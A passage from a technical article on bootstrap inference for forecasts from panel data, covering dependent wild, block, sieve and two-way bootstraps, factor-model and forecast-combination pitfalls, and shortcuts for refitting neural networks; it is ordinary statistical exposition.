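The block wild bootstrap treats December and the following January as unrelated if a block happens to end between them. The dependent wild bootstrap, which Shao proposed in 2010, avoids these breaks. Every month has its own multiplier, but multipliers close in time are correlated:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_t, \eta_s) = k\!\left(\frac{t-s}{\ell}\right), \qquad \text{for example } k(x) = \max(1-|x|,\,0).$$

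With $\ell = 12$, the multipliers of adjacent months have a correlation of 11/12, and those of months a year or more apart are uncorrelated. Some functions $k$ don't give a valid set of correlations. Djogbenou and colleagues list the triangular function above and Parzen's among those that always do.

The dependent version also extends the standard error that needs no retraining. Let $S_t = \sum_i a_{i,t}\hat e_{i,t}$ be month $t$'s weighted sum of residuals, with weights from the Fourier regression. When the forecast is a fixed weighted sum of the outcomes, the bootstrap standard error equals

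$$\widehat{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} k\!\left(\frac{t-s}{\ell}\right) S_t\,S_s}.$$

Without the terms for $t \neq s$, this is the formula of Liao and colleagues. In the running example, the full formula typically gives 0.72, like the block version, but it varies less from sample to sample (by about 13% instead of 16%) because it does not depend on where the blocks start.

Palm and Nagler (2023), in *An Online Bootstrap for Time Series*, use multipliers that are simpler to program. Each is a fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

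$$\eta_t = r\,\eta_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\zeta_t, \qquad \zeta_t \sim N(0,1).$$

In their version, the weights average 1 instead of 0, and $r$ rises slowly as the series gets longer. With their recommended setting, $r$ reaches about 0.90 at the 240th observation.

### Drawing blocks of whole periods

Older block bootstraps resample the data instead of multiplying residuals. Künsch proposed one of these, the moving block bootstrap, in 1989. A series of 240 months contains 229 overlapping blocks of 12 consecutive months. The analyst draws 20 of them with replacement and joins them in the order drawn. In a panel, each block must contain every stock's data for its 12 months. Drawing blocks separately for each stock would preserve the correlation over time but break up the common shocks, and the interval would again be far too narrow.

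Variants of the block bootstrap fix small defects. The first month of the sample belongs to only one of the 229 blocks, while a month in the middle belongs to twelve. The circular block bootstrap joins the end of the sample to its beginning, so that all months are equally likely to be drawn. Fixed-length blocks also produce a series whose behaviour depends on the position within the block. The stationary bootstrap of Politis and Romano avoids this with blocks of random length, for example by starting a new block after each month with a probability of 1/12. Gilda, Heidrich and Kiraly (2024) describe *tsbootstrap*, a Python package with these methods and a tapered version that gives less weight to the ends of each block.

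The analyst can draw blocks of complete rows or blocks of residuals. Drawing rows keeps each outcome with its own predictors, even where two blocks meet and the artificial panel jumps from, say, 1987 to 2003. The method therefore does not rely on the fitted model to generate data, and it varies the predictors as well as the errors. Blocks of residuals are awkward when firms enter and leave the panel, because residuals from the firms listed in 1987 cannot all be matched to firms listed in 2003. The wild versions avoid this problem by leaving each residual with its own stock and month, which also keeps turbulent years in place. These are strong reasons to prefer the wild versions for stock panels, though none of these block methods handles lasting unit effects without a further multiplier.

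### The autoregressive sieve

The sieve bootstrap models the dependence over time instead of resampling blocks. *AR-Sieve Bootstrap for the Random Forest and a simulation-based comparison with rangerts* (Fokam, Jentsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for a single series. The analyst fits an autoregression, which predicts each value from the previous few, and chooses the number of lags with a common criterion such as Akaike's. The analyst then centres the residuals on zero, draws from them with replacement, and runs the autoregression forward with these draws to produce an artificial series.

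For a panel, the natural version applies this method to the period averages of the residuals, weighted as in the forecast. In the running example, a first-order autoregression gives a typical standard error of 0.78, closer to the true 0.79 than any of the block estimates in the next table. The estimate also varies about 12% less between samples than the one from 12-month blocks. The method does better because it assumes that the shock follows a first-order autoregression, which is true in this example.

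Sources differ on which series the sieve bootstrap suits. Gilda and colleagues do not recommend it for series that are not autoregressive, while Fokam and colleagues, citing theoretical work, consider it valid for a wider range of processes. An autoregression with many lags can imitate most patterns of correlation, but redrawing the residuals scatters volatile months across the sample. The sieve therefore does not reproduce periods of high volatility, which are common in panels of stock returns.

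### How long a block should be

Short blocks break the correlation at the boundaries between blocks, so the standard error is too small on average. Long blocks are few in number, so the standard error varies a lot from sample to sample. With very long blocks, the standard error also becomes too small again, because the residuals sum to zero over the whole sample and each block total contains less of the slow variation. The next table shows both effects for the 500 stocks with $\phi = 0.5$ and a true standard error of 0.79.

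| Months per block | Blocks | Typical standard error | Its variation between samples | Coverage at the typical value | Coverage allowing for the variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 240 | 0.45 | 6% | 74% | 74% |
| 6 | 40 | 0.69 | 11% | 91% | 90% |
| 12 | 20 | 0.72 | 16% | 93% | 91% |
| 24 | 10 | 0.73 | 24% | 93% | 90% |
| 48 | 5 | 0.70 | 35% | 92% | 84% |

Going from no blocks to six-month blocks improves coverage far more than any further change in block length. Block lengths from 6 to 24 months give about the same coverage, and nothing in the table reaches 95%. With 20 blocks, replacing 1.96 with 2.09, the corresponding value of the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, raises coverage from 91% to 93%.

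If the analyst wants the most accurate estimate of the variance, the best length has a simple form. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\ell$, and the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to $\ell/T$. For non-overlapping blocks and a shock with autocorrelation $\phi$, the squared bias plus the variance is smallest at

$$\ell \approx \left(\frac{2\phi}{1-\phi^2}\right)^{2/3} T^{1/3}.$$

With 240 months this gives 3.5 months for $\phi = 0.2$, 7.5 for $\phi = 0.5$ and 17 for $\phi = 0.8$. Palm and Nagler use $T^{1/3}$ for the block method in their simulations, which would be 6 months here. Somewhat longer blocks are safer for an interval, because underestimating the variance reduces coverage more than a noisy estimate does, unless there are very few blocks. Djogbenou and colleagues use a rule by Andrews that calculates a bandwidth from the estimated persistence of the errors, and they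 round it down to get the block length.

Overlapping outcomes need blocks much longer than the forecast horizon. For twelve-month returns, 12-month blocks capture about two thirds of the variance, which gives 89% coverage even before accounting for noise in the estimate. Lee recommends resampling the underlying series and recomputing the overlapping statistic from it. For returns, this means generating artificial monthly returns and adding them up into twelve-month outcomes. This reproduces the overlap automatically, so the blocks only need to be long enough to capture any persistence in the monthly returns.

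Whatever rule an analyst uses, trying several block lengths is an easy check. If the standard error keeps growing with the block length, the errors stay correlated for longer than a block. If it levels off, as it does between 12 and 24 months in the table, the exact choice is unimportant. If it jumps around, there are too few blocks for any of the results to be reliable. The analyst should name the main length in advance to avoid the temptation to report whichever one gives the narrowest interval.

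Lee tests whether an extra predictor improves forecasts of large monthly losses for eight US return factors, such as the market and momentum. For each factor and each of the 120 months from 2015 to 2024, Lee computes the difference in forecast loss with and without the predictor. The bootstrap draws 4,000 resamples in circular blocks of 12 months, keeping each month's eight differences together. Lee also checks the results with blocks of 6, 24 and 36 months. The predictor increased the average forecast loss by 0.00236, with a bootstrap interval from 0.0004 to 0.0046 for 12-month blocks.

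Lee calls this a descriptive range rather than a confidence interval. The bootstrap does not refit the forecasting models, so it omits the uncertainty from training them. The series may also have changed over the decade. The 36-month check is weak too, because 120 months contain only about three blocks of that length.

### When past outcomes are predictors

Adding lagged outcomes to the predictors removes much of the correlation in the errors. But if last month's electricity use predicts this month's, the artificial use for March should perhaps depend on the artificial use for February.

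A fixed-design bootstrap ignores this. It keeps the observed February value as the predictor and changes only the outcome for March. A recursive bootstrap generates the series one period at a time:

$$y_t^* = \hat g(y_{t-1}^*) + e_t^* .$$

Wu and Politis (2024), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Nonlinear Autoregressive Models*, use the recursive form of the bootstrap. They start from a randomly chosen stretch of the data, run the fitted model forward with resampled residuals, and refit it to the resulting artificial series. Before forecasting, they replace the end of that series with the last observed values, because the real forecast starts from those values.

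One argument for regenerating the series recursively is that the distribution of the estimated coefficients depends on how the whole series behaves, especially if the model is not exactly right. However, a series generated from a wrong model would have that model's faults. Recursion has its clearest advantage in short samples. With 24 monthly readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, least squares gives about 0.40 on average, because the estimate is biased towards zero. Recursive refits fall below the original estimate by a similar amount, so the analyst can see the bias. Refits with fixed predictors don't show it, because they centre exactly on the original estimate. With 240 readings, the bias is only about 0.01.

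A model estimated from a short sample can be close to unstable, and an artificial series generated recursively from it then moves far outside the range of the data. Wu and Politis discarded and reran simulations whose predictions were abnormally large or small. The risk is greater with a neural network, because its behaviour outside the range of the training data is arbitrary.

Djogbenou and colleagues tried recursive generation for regressions with lagged outcomes, found no noticeable improvement, and used fixed predictors throughout. For a panel of stocks, fixed predictors are usually the only practical choice. A recursive version would have to recompute each stock's momentum, volatility and market value from the artificial returns and rank all stocks again every month, and it could not generate characteristics that come from company accounts. For electricity meters, where the lagged outcome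 is the only predictor that depends on past errors, recursion takes little extra work, and comparing the two versions is worthwhile if the history is short. In either version, all units must share the month's multiplier.

### Tests with time-series learners

These tests cover the parts of the method, using single time series or regressions on a few factors. None evaluates a pooled network on a panel with persistent common shocks.

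Palm and Nagler give the most direct evidence that drawing a separate multiplier for each period fails when data are dependent over time. They simulated averages of five kinds of series, computed 90% intervals from 250 bootstrap samples, and repeated this 250 times. All three bootstraps they compared worked on independent data, but independent multipliers failed badly in the other cases, even when the dependence reached back only two periods. For that series, the running example's arithmetic predicts about 72% coverage instead of 90%. Another series gives each past shock half the weight of the one after it, up to 20 periods back, which almost exactly matches the common shock in the running example.

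Their block-type and autoregressive multipliers had roughly correct coverage in all five cases, including one with volatility that rises and falls as in financial markets. But with 250 repetitions, a coverage rate has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to detect a shortfall of the size in the table of block lengths. The autoregressive multipliers were slightly less accurate than blocks but much faster when data arrive continuously. At around 1,700 observations, updating them took milliseconds, while lengthening the blocks took 20 seconds.

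Palm and Nagler also suggest applying their weights to a trained model by multiplying each observation's term in the training loss. They support this with a mathematical approximation but did not simulate it. Their weights come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so about 16% of them are negative. With squared error, a flexible network can lower the loss without limit by increasing its error on a negatively weighted observation. Weights in the loss should therefore be positive, though weights that multiply the residuals can safely have either sign.

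In simulations by Djogbenou and colleagues, the advantage of blocks was smaller than the theory might suggest. The simulations used 50 or 100 periods, an estimated factor as the predictor, and errors that were independent, overlapped for twelve periods, or had an autocorrelation of 0.8. With correlated errors, the ordinary wild bootstrap had lower coverage than the block and dependent versions when the intervals allowed unequal tails, but there was little difference for symmetric intervals. The dependent wild bootstrap did slightly better than blocks. All the intervals divided each estimate's error by a standard error that already allowed for correlation over time, which probably protected the ordinary wild bootstrap. The time-clustered interval for a pooled network does not divide by such a standard error, so it has no similar protection.

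Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Localized Neural Network Modelling of Time Series*, tested the dependent wild bootstrap on a neural network with one hidden layer, whose neurons each respond only within a small region of the predictors. The model also has a separate coefficient for the effect of a policy. They simulated samples of 800 to 2,400 periods with 2, 8 or 14 predictors and errors with an autocorrelation of 0.5. Over 1,000 repetitions with 200 bootstrap samples each, most of the 95% intervals had coverage between 90% and 97%. Coverage was lower for large networks without a penalty that removes irrelevant predictors. With 14 predictors and 800 periods, the interval for the network's function contained the truth only 83% of the time.

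Gao and colleagues' design was an easier test than it looks, because they drew the predictors independently. The products of predictor and error were therefore uncorrelated over time, even though the errors were correlated. By the formula for slopes, an ordinary wild bootstrap should have done as well, but they did not report one for comparison.

Gao and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, correlation over time has no effect on the interval for the network's function at a single point. The value there depends only on observations with similar predictors, which usually lie far apart in time in a single series. This result does not carry over to a pooled panel, because every month contains stocks with nearly any combination of characteristics. Observations with similar predictors therefore come from consecutive months, and a persistent common shock affects all of them.

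Wu and Politis tested how refitting the model on a regenerated series affects prediction intervals. They simulated seven nonlinear autoregressions with known forms and unknown coefficients, each 5,000 times, and built 95% prediction intervals for the next five values. Refitting made little difference with 400 observations but could matter a great deal with 50. For the hardest model with 50 observations, coverage at five steps ahead was 85% when the interval ignored estimation error, 89% with refits, and 90% when the residuals also came from fits that left out the observation in question. It was 95% when the true model was known. For one model with 50 observations, the five-step interval with refits was on average 59% wider than the one based on the true model. The errors in these simulations were independent once the model accounted for past values, so the results support the recursive bootstrap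 but don't test the block bootstrap.

Random forests use the bootstrap to produce the forecast itself, training each tree on its own resample and averaging the trees. Fokam and colleagues compared forests with ordinary, block and sieve resampling on 25 simulated processes of 100, 500 and 1,000 periods, with 1,000 repetitions of each. The sieve lowered the median squared forecast error by up to 13% one step ahead and up to 16% five steps ahead, but took up to twice as long to run. Block resampling did no better than ordinary resampling on these series, none of which was seasonal. Nearly all of the processes were linear, which favours the sieve because it generates its resamples from a linear autoregression. The plain autoregression was slightly more accurate on average than the best forest. Fokam and colleagues did not compute intervals, so their results do not show whether the spread of the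 trees reflects the uncertainty of the forecast.

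## Cases where resampling whole periods fails

Giving all units in a period the same multiplier works when common shocks dominate the forecast's error, the analyst observes the predictors directly, and the forecast comes from a single model. Lasting differences between units violate the first condition, estimated predictors violate the second, and averages of several models violate the third. With lasting differences between units, the interval can be one-fifth as wide as it should be.

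### Lasting differences between units

The utility in the earlier example has meters in 50 buildings over 400 weeks. Unit effects account for 20 of the total error variance of 100, common shocks for 5 and idiosyncratic errors for 75. The true standard error of the pooled mean is 0.65. The residuals of the fitted mean are

$$\hat e_{i,t} = (c_t - \bar c) + (a_i - \bar a) + (u_{i,t} - \bar u).$$

A bootstrap with one multiplier per week depends only on each week's total. Every week contains the same 50 buildings, and their effects, measured from the sample average, cancel exactly:

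$$\sum_i (a_i - \bar a) = 0.$$

The weekly averages contain only the common shocks and some idiosyncratic noise, so their variance is $5 + 75/50 = 6.5$. The bootstrap standard error is therefore $\sqrt{6.5/400} = 0.127$, a fifth of the true standard error, and a nominal 95% interval contains its target about 30% of the time. Per-stock multipliers lose the common shocks in the same way.

| Multiplier | Standard error | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
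| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per observation | 0.071 | ±0.14 | 17% |
| One per week | 0.127 | ±0.25 | 30% |
| One per building | 0.629 | ±1.23 | 94% |

Longer histories make the weekly version worse. With 1,600 weeks, its standard error halves, but the true standard error hardly changes because the sample still has only 50 buildings. Coverage falls to 16%.

The analyst can repair the interval by drawing one multiplier for each building, applying it to the building's whole history, and refitting the model. This also handles errors that persist for a few weeks within a building, because the multiplier changes the sign or size of the whole history together. The resulting standard error is noisier. With 50 buildings, it varies by about 10% from sample to sample, which lowers coverage by roughly half a percentage point.

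If the forecast is for the same 50 buildings, the true standard error is only 0.13. Weekly multipliers then give the right interval, and building multipliers would make it five times too wide.

Using one multiplier per unit also assumes that the units are unrelated. Suppose the 50 buildings stand on ten estates of five, and the effects of two buildings on the same estate have a correlation of 0.5 because the same contractor built both. The true standard error rises to 1.10, but the bootstrap still gives about 0.62, so coverage drops to about 73%. If the analyst knows which buildings share an estate, each estate should have one multiplier. If similarity fades gradually with distance, neighbouring units need correlated multipliers.

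### Dependence in both directions

When unit effects and common shocks both matter, the simplest standard error adds the two clustered variances. Let $R_i$ be the sum of unit $i$'s residuals and $S_t$ the sum of period $t$'s. As Chiang and colleagues describe, the most popular two-way formula, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller published in 2011, is for a pooled mean

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \frac{1}{(NT)^2}\Bigl[\sum_i R_i^2 + \sum_t S_t^2 - \sum_{i,t}\hat e_{i,t}^{\,2}\Bigr].$$

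The last term corrects for double counting, because each observation's squared error appears in both its unit's total and its period's total. For the 50 buildings, the variance is 0.396 + 0.016 − 0.005 = 0.407, and the standard error is 0.64.

The formula still treats observations that share neither a unit nor a period as unrelated. But if a common shock persists, one building's error in March is related to another building's error in April. Chiang and colleagues therefore add the products of period totals that lie $m$ periods apart, for $m$ up to a limit $M$, with weights $1 - m/(M+1)$. They leave out the products of a unit's own errors because the unit totals already include them. For moderate persistence, they mention a rule of thumb, $M = 0.75\,T^{1/3}$, which gives 5.5 for 400 weeks.

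In small panels, the subtraction in the two-way formula can make the standard error too small. In the panel of three stocks over four months, the three sums were 2, 648 and 224, so the two-way standard error is $\sqrt{2 + 648 - 224}/12 = 1.72$, lower than the 2.12 from monthly multipliers alone. The common shocks cancel within each stock's fitted residuals, so the first sum hardly contains them, but the formula still subtracts them. The estimated variance can even be negative, and the usual fix of replacing it with zero gives a standard error of zero. With few units or periods, it is safer to compute both one-way standard errors too and use the largest of the three.

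The correction can still be needed when the model includes intercepts for every unit and period. Chiang and colleagues construct an example in which the predictor and the error each contain common shocks multiplied by unit-specific exposures. Removing both sets of intercepts leaves the products of predictor and error correlated within units and within periods.

### A wild bootstrap with two sets of multipliers

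A two-way bootstrap has to reproduce dependence both across units and over time in one artificial panel. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap draws units and periods separately, with replacement, and keeps the observations for the drawn units in the drawn periods. Hounyo and Lin note that this tends to inflate the variance of the idiosyncratic part. If all errors are independent, the noise enters through the unit draws, the period draws and their combination, so the bootstrap variance is three times the true variance.

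The projection-based wild bootstrap of Hounyo and Lin avoids this by splitting the errors first:

1. Fit the regression and multiply each residual by its predictors to get a score, $\hat s_{i,t}$. For a pooled mean, the score is the residual itself.
2. Split each score into a unit average $\hat a_i$, a period average $\hat d_t$ and a remainder $\hat w_{i,t}$.
3. Estimate how much of the variance of the two sets of averages is leftover idiosyncratic noise, and shrink the averages accordingly.
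4. Draw a multiplier $\eta_i$ for every unit and $\eta_t$ for every period, and build the artificial scores
$$s^*_{i,t} = \hat a_i\,\eta_i + \hat d_t\,\eta_t + \hat w_{i,t}\,\eta_i\,\eta_t .$$
5. Add up the artificial scores and convert the total into new coefficients. A linear regression needs no refitting for this.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and take the interval from the spread of the coefficients.

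The remainder uses the same multipliers as the averages because a unit's average error may be related to its exposure to common shocks, and separate draws would break that relation.

The shrinking in step 3 matters most when no source of uncertainty dominates. In the panel of 50 units and 40 periods, where the common and unit components each make up 1% of the variance, the true standard error is 0.31. Without shrinking, the two-way bootstrap gives 0.44. Period multipliers alone give 0.27, which implies 92% coverage. A two-way bootstrap without shrinking can therefore be less accurate than a one-way bootstrap that ignores the unit effects.

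The period multipliers are plus or minus one. Each keeps the previous period's sign with probability $(1+q)/2$ and switches otherwise, so multipliers $h$ periods apart have a correlation of $q^h$. A rule sets $q$ from the persistence of the period totals in the data. For the running example of 240 months with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the rule gives $q = 0.81$, and runs of equal signs last 10 or 11 months on average, close to the block lengths that worked well for persistent shocks.

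The unit multipliers are correlated according to distance, with the correlation falling to zero beyond a chosen range, so the analyst needs a way to measure the distance between units. Addresses can provide this for meters, but firms need some other measure, such as similarity of industry. Hounyo and Lin say the best choice of range is still an open question.

Their recommended version also has a rule for weak unit and period components. It first runs a lenient bootstrap that keeps even small components, then tests whether the draws follow a normal distribution. If they do, it keeps the lenient result; otherwise it reruns the bootstrap with a stricter threshold that sets small components to zero. It does this because shocks with exposures of mixed sign, which make estimates non-normal, can also make a unit or period component appear where none exists.

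Hounyo and Lin tested the method on a linear regression with a constant and four predictors, drawing 5,000 samples for each of five designs and 999 bootstrap replications per sample. They plotted how often a 5% test rejected a true hypothesis:

- With strong links in both directions, all the methods they compared improved as the panel grew.
- With independent errors, all of them performed adequately.
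- With intermediate links and a normal limit, the strict version rejected far too often even in large samples, while the lenient and recommended versions did well.
- With exposures that average zero and no unit or period components, the lenient version failed and the others did well.
- With intermediate links and such exposures together, every method stopped improving once the panel was large.

The last design belongs to the fifth regime, which has no reliable method. The paper shows that a bootstrap using the true unit and period variances would work there, so the only obstacle is that these variances are unknown. It also shows that a method valid in the other four regimes cannot guarantee wide enough intervals in the fifth.

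The procedure for identifying the panel type needs a fair amount of data. With 20 units and 20 periods, it identified strong links 99% of the time, but independent errors only 69% of the time and intermediate links with a normal limit only 54%. With 200 of each, it was right at least 92% of the time in every design. Misclassification does less harm than one might expect from these rates, because the recommended version does not depend on a sharp boundary between the types.

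### Drawing blocks of periods and units together

The same problem arises with a different estimator when bootstrapping panel vector autoregressions. A vector autoregression predicts several series, such as a country's output, prices and interest rate, from their own recent values. In the panel version, every country has its own coefficients, and the estimate of interest is their average. Empting, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Inference in Panel SVARs with Two-Way Dependence*, compare three ways of drawing the residuals: in blocks over time, across countries, or in both directions. They then generate each country's series recursively from the drawn residuals and estimate everything again.

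The joint scheme is provably valid when errors are linked in both directions. In simulations, its coverage was close to the nominal level, while resampling only across countries produced intervals that were much too narrow. That narrowness is consistent with the failure of per-stock multipliers.

Of the two 2026 methods, the wild bootstrap suits panels with gaps or turbulent periods, and the recursive block bootstrap suits short histories where past outcomes are used as predictors. Empting and colleagues also correct for the bias in the coefficients that short histories cause. Their intervals are for impulse responses, which trace the effect of one shock over the following periods, and their proof of validity assumes a limit on how much the countries differ as their number grows.

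### Factors estimated from a panel

Drawing whole periods also fails in a common two-stage forecast. Economists often have many related series, such as the prices of dozens of commodities, and only one outcome to forecast, such as inflation. They first summarise the series in a few common factors and then regress the outcome on the factors:

$$X_{i,t} = \lambda_i F_t + e_{i,t}, \qquad y_{t+1} = \alpha F_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

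The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly series $i$ follows the factor $F_t$. The factor is unobserved, so the analyst estimates it by principal components, a method that finds the factors and loadings that fit the panel best by least squares. The error $e_{i,t}$ is the part of series $i$ that the factor doesn't explain, and it can still be correlated between related series, such as corn and wheat.

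Noise in the estimated factor biases its coefficient towards zero. This noise comes from an average of the leftover errors, weighted by the loadings. It shrinks as the number of series $N$ grows, but correlated errors average out less than independent ones. The bias is significant relative to the standard error unless $\sqrt T/N$ is small. *Bootstrapping Factor Models With Cross Sectional Dependence* (Gonçalves and Perron, 2018) reports values of this ratio of 0.76 for a study of inflation and 1.9 for a study of stock returns, both too large to ignore.

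A valid bootstrap must reproduce this noise. Drawing each period's residuals as a complete set removes it entirely, even though this preserves every correlation between series. Suppose three series have equal loadings, so that the estimated factor is their average. If their values in one month are 5, 8 and 11, the estimated factor is 8 and the residuals are −3, 0 and +3, which sum to zero. The residuals of every other month also sum to zero, so adding any month's residuals to the fitted values leaves the average at 8, and the factor estimated from the artificial data has no error.

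With unequal loadings, the same thing happens to the weighted sum, because least squares forces

$$\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i\,\tilde e_{i,t} = 0 \quad\text{for every } t,$$

where the tildes mark estimates. The result holds for any number of series and periods, for single periods and for blocks. One multiplier per period has the same defect, since multiplying a sum of zero by any number leaves it at zero. Gonçalves and Perron point out that the failure does not depend on correlation between the series. Even with independent leftover errors, the bootstrap would miss the bias.

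An earlier wild bootstrap by the same two economists gives every series its own multiplier in every period. In the example, flipping only the first residual changes the values to 11, 8 and 11, and the factor to 10. This restores the noise but treats the leftover errors as independent, so the noise is too small when neighbouring series move together. Their 2018 remedy keeps the correlations:

1. Estimate the factors and loadings, and keep the leftover errors.
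2. Estimate the covariance of the leftover errors for every pair of series, and set the small covariances to zero. Cross-validation, which tests candidate values on data left out of the estimate, chooses the threshold.
3. For each period, draw a new set of errors with this covariance matrix and add them to the fitted panel.
4. Estimate the factors again from the artificial panel.
5. Generate new outcomes with an ordinary wild bootstrap, and regress them on the new factors.

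The second step is essential because the unedited covariance matrix comes from the same residuals, so errors drawn from it would again have a weighted sum of zero. The method also requires that most pairs of series have no covariance once the factors are removed, which is plausible if the factors capture most of the common movement. Principal components determine factors only up to sign and rotation, so the analyst must align the new factors with the original ones before comparing coefficients.

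Gonçalves and Perron simulated 5,000 samples with one factor, whose true coefficient was 1, and ran 399 bootstrap replications for each sample. The next table shows the coverage of their 95% intervals.

| Method | 50 series, 50 periods | 50 series, 200 periods | 200 series, 200 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard formula, no bias correction | 70.5% | 52.8% | 89.0% |
| Drawing whole periods | 79.1% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
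| One multiplier per series and period | 87.0% | 78.2% | 92.6% |
| Errors from the edited covariance matrix | 87.9% | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The invalid methods get worse with more periods, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays. With 50 series and 50 periods, the true bias was −0.13. The new bootstrap reproduced only −0.06 of it, and resampling whole periods reproduced −0.02. The new bootstrap's coverage reaches 94% only with 200 series.

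The choice of method can change a conclusion about real data. In a model of US inflation from 1983 to 2008 with factors from 21 commodities, one factor had an estimated coefficient of −0.067. The standard 90% interval ran from −0.12 to −0.02, and resampling whole months gave −0.17 to −0.02. The new method gave −0.27 to −0.06, which suggests the factor had a stronger effect than estimated.

These intervals are for coefficients. A forecast also depends on the current value of the factor, whose estimate has its own noise, and Gonçalves and Perron leave the proof for that part to future work. A pooled network that uses observed stock characteristics avoids this problem because it has no factors to estimate before training.

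### Averages of several forecasting models

Forecasters often average several models that use different predictors. The models are fit to the same history, so their errors are related, and a natural bootstrap resamples whole periods, keeping all the models' residuals for each period together. *Estimating the Variance of a Combined Forecast* (Hounyo and Lahiri, 2021) shows that this adds a spurious term to the variance.

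The extra term comes from predictors that some models omit. The residual of model $j$ is

$$\hat e^{(j)}_t = \hat e_t + \hat b^{(j)}_t,$$

where $\hat e_t$ is the residual of a full model with every predictor and $\hat b^{(j)}_t$ is the part that model $j$ misses. The stacked bootstrap treats both parts as random noise. If the full model's error variance is 4 and the omitted predictors contribute 1, the bootstrap uses a variance of 5 for that model, and its standard error is 12% too large.

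The remedy is to take all the noise from the full model:

1. Fit a model with all available predictors and keep its residuals.
2. Draw artificial errors from these residuals, using blocks or correlated multipliers if the errors persist.
3. Add the same artificial errors to the fitted values of every model, keeping each model's own predictors.
4. Refit every model, average the forecasts with the original weights, and repeat.

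Sharing the errors preserves the correlation between the models' forecasts. In a simulation with 200 periods, Hounyo and Lahiri took an equal-weighted average of all 32 linear models that can be built from five regressors. Across 1,000 samples, the variance estimates from the stacked bootstrap had much larger mean squared errors than those from the new method. Blocks worked better than correlated multipliers in most settings.

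The theoretical case against stacking is weaker than in the two previous problems. In the paper's large-sample theory, the effects of optional predictors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so the spurious term shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/T$. The failure therefore matters when omitted effects are large for the sample at hand. The failure also depends on treating the predictors as fixed. If another sample would have had different predictors, the omitted part would have varied too, and some of the extra width would be justified.

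The remedy estimates a variance, which is not enough by itself to give a valid interval. Omitting predictors biases forecasts, and Hounyo and Lahiri explain that analysts cannot estimate this bias from the data accurately enough to centre the interval correctly. The weights must also be fixed in advance, because estimating them from the data makes the variance depend on the same unknown omitted effects, and the bootstrap is then no longer reliable.

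### What carries over to neural networks

The proofs for all these remedies concern linear models. Hounyo and Lin cover least-squares regression, as do Chiang and colleagues. Empting and colleagues cover linear autoregressions, and the factor and averaging results combine least squares with principal components or fixed weights. The theorem by Liao and colleagues covers neural networks, but it assumes that there are no lasting unit effects and that months are independent.

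The failures of resampling whole periods extend to neural networks more readily than the remedies do. Unit effects cancel within each period's residuals because the fitted model has absorbed their average, and any flexible network trained by least squares does nearly the same. The Riesz representer argument may also offer a way to repair the interval. If a network's forecast error is close to a weighted sum of the errors in the data, a bootstrap with one multiplier per unit should reproduce the unit part of that sum, but this has not been proved or tested on trained networks.

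A two-way standard error for a network takes little compute. The analyst multiplies each residual by its weight from the Fourier regression and applies the two-way formula to the products, without dividing by $(NT)^2$ because the products are already scaled. A two-way bootstrap that retrains the network is harder to justify. Hounyo and Lin split scores, but retraining needs artificial outcomes and therefore artificial residuals. Scores and residuals are the same for a pooled mean, but when a predictor is persistent, its product with the residual can have a unit component even if the residual has none.

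Neural networks pose a further problem when slow-moving predictors let them fit the unit effects. Held-out residuals reveal this, but networks retrained on artificial data may fit the artificial unit effects too, and the linear theory doesn't cover how the retrained networks then behave.

The exact cancellation does not hold for factors from an autoencoder, a network that compresses many series into a few numbers, because the network does not choose each period's factors freely. The loss of noise may be smaller or nearly as large. Either way, the bootstrap has to repeat the compression on every artificial panel, because reusing the original factors leaves out their estimation error.

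Networks whose forecasts are averaged need to be trained on the same artificial errors even when they omit no predictors. If ten similar networks each train on separately drawn errors, much of the variation cancels in the average. If the networks responded identically to the errors, the standard error would be $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times too small. A large network with all predictors can serve as the full model, provided that its residuals come from held-out periods.

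The next table gives a starting point for each situation once the analyst has estimated the three variance terms from held-out residuals.

| Situation | What to resample | Extent of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common shocks dominate and are unrelated over time | One multiplier per period | Fully retrained neural networks |
| Common shocks dominate and persist | One multiplier per block of periods | Linear models |
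| Unit effects dominate, forecast for new units | One multiplier per unit, or per group of related units | Linear models |
| Unit effects dominate, forecast for the same units | Periods, after treating the unit effects as part of the target | Linear models |
| Unit and common terms are both sizeable | Two-way multipliers with shrinking, or the two-way standard error | Linear models |
| Both terms weak, exposures of mixed sign | No reliable method; compare several and report the widest interval | Impossibility result for linear models |
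| Predictors are factors estimated from a panel | Leftover errors from an edited covariance matrix, with the factors estimated again | Linear models, coefficients only |
| Average of several models | The same errors from the full model for every member | Linear models with fixed weights, variance only |

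## Refitting the network on each bootstrap sample

Drawing the multipliers takes almost no computing time, but refitting the network can take days. In the simulation by Liao and colleagues, the original network trained for 500 epochs, so 100 full refits would have taken another 50,000 epochs. Their shortcut, the k-step bootstrap, took 1,000 epochs.

### Starting from the trained network

The k-step bootstrap copies the trained network and trains the copy on the artificial outcomes for only $k$ more epochs. Liao and colleagues suggest a $k$ of about 10 or 20. The analyst records the copy's forecast, then starts the next draw from the original weights.

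The trained network is a good starting point for the refit because the artificial outcomes are its own fitted values plus multiplied residuals. The refit only has to respond to this noise, whereas a network with random starting weights would have to learn the whole function again. In the panel of 500 stocks over 240 months, responding to the noise moves the average forecast by about 0.46 points.

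Davidson and MacKinnon developed the idea in 1999, and Andrews extended it in 2002, for nonlinear statistical models that analysts fit with Newton's method or similar methods. Near the solution, each Newton step roughly squares the remaining error, so an error of 0.1 becomes about 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two. Networks usually train with variants of gradient descent such as Adam, which remove only part of the remaining error with each step.

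Because of this difference, the theory does not cover the shortcut. Liao and colleagues prove that their bootstrap interval is valid when each refitted network minimises the squared error on its artificial data. The proof requires the minimum because the remaining errors, weighted by the Riesz representer, average zero only there, and they may not after ten epochs. The evidence for the shortcut therefore comes from the simulation, which tested one kind of forecast, the average over all 500 stocks, with $k = 10$.

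### How many epochs are enough

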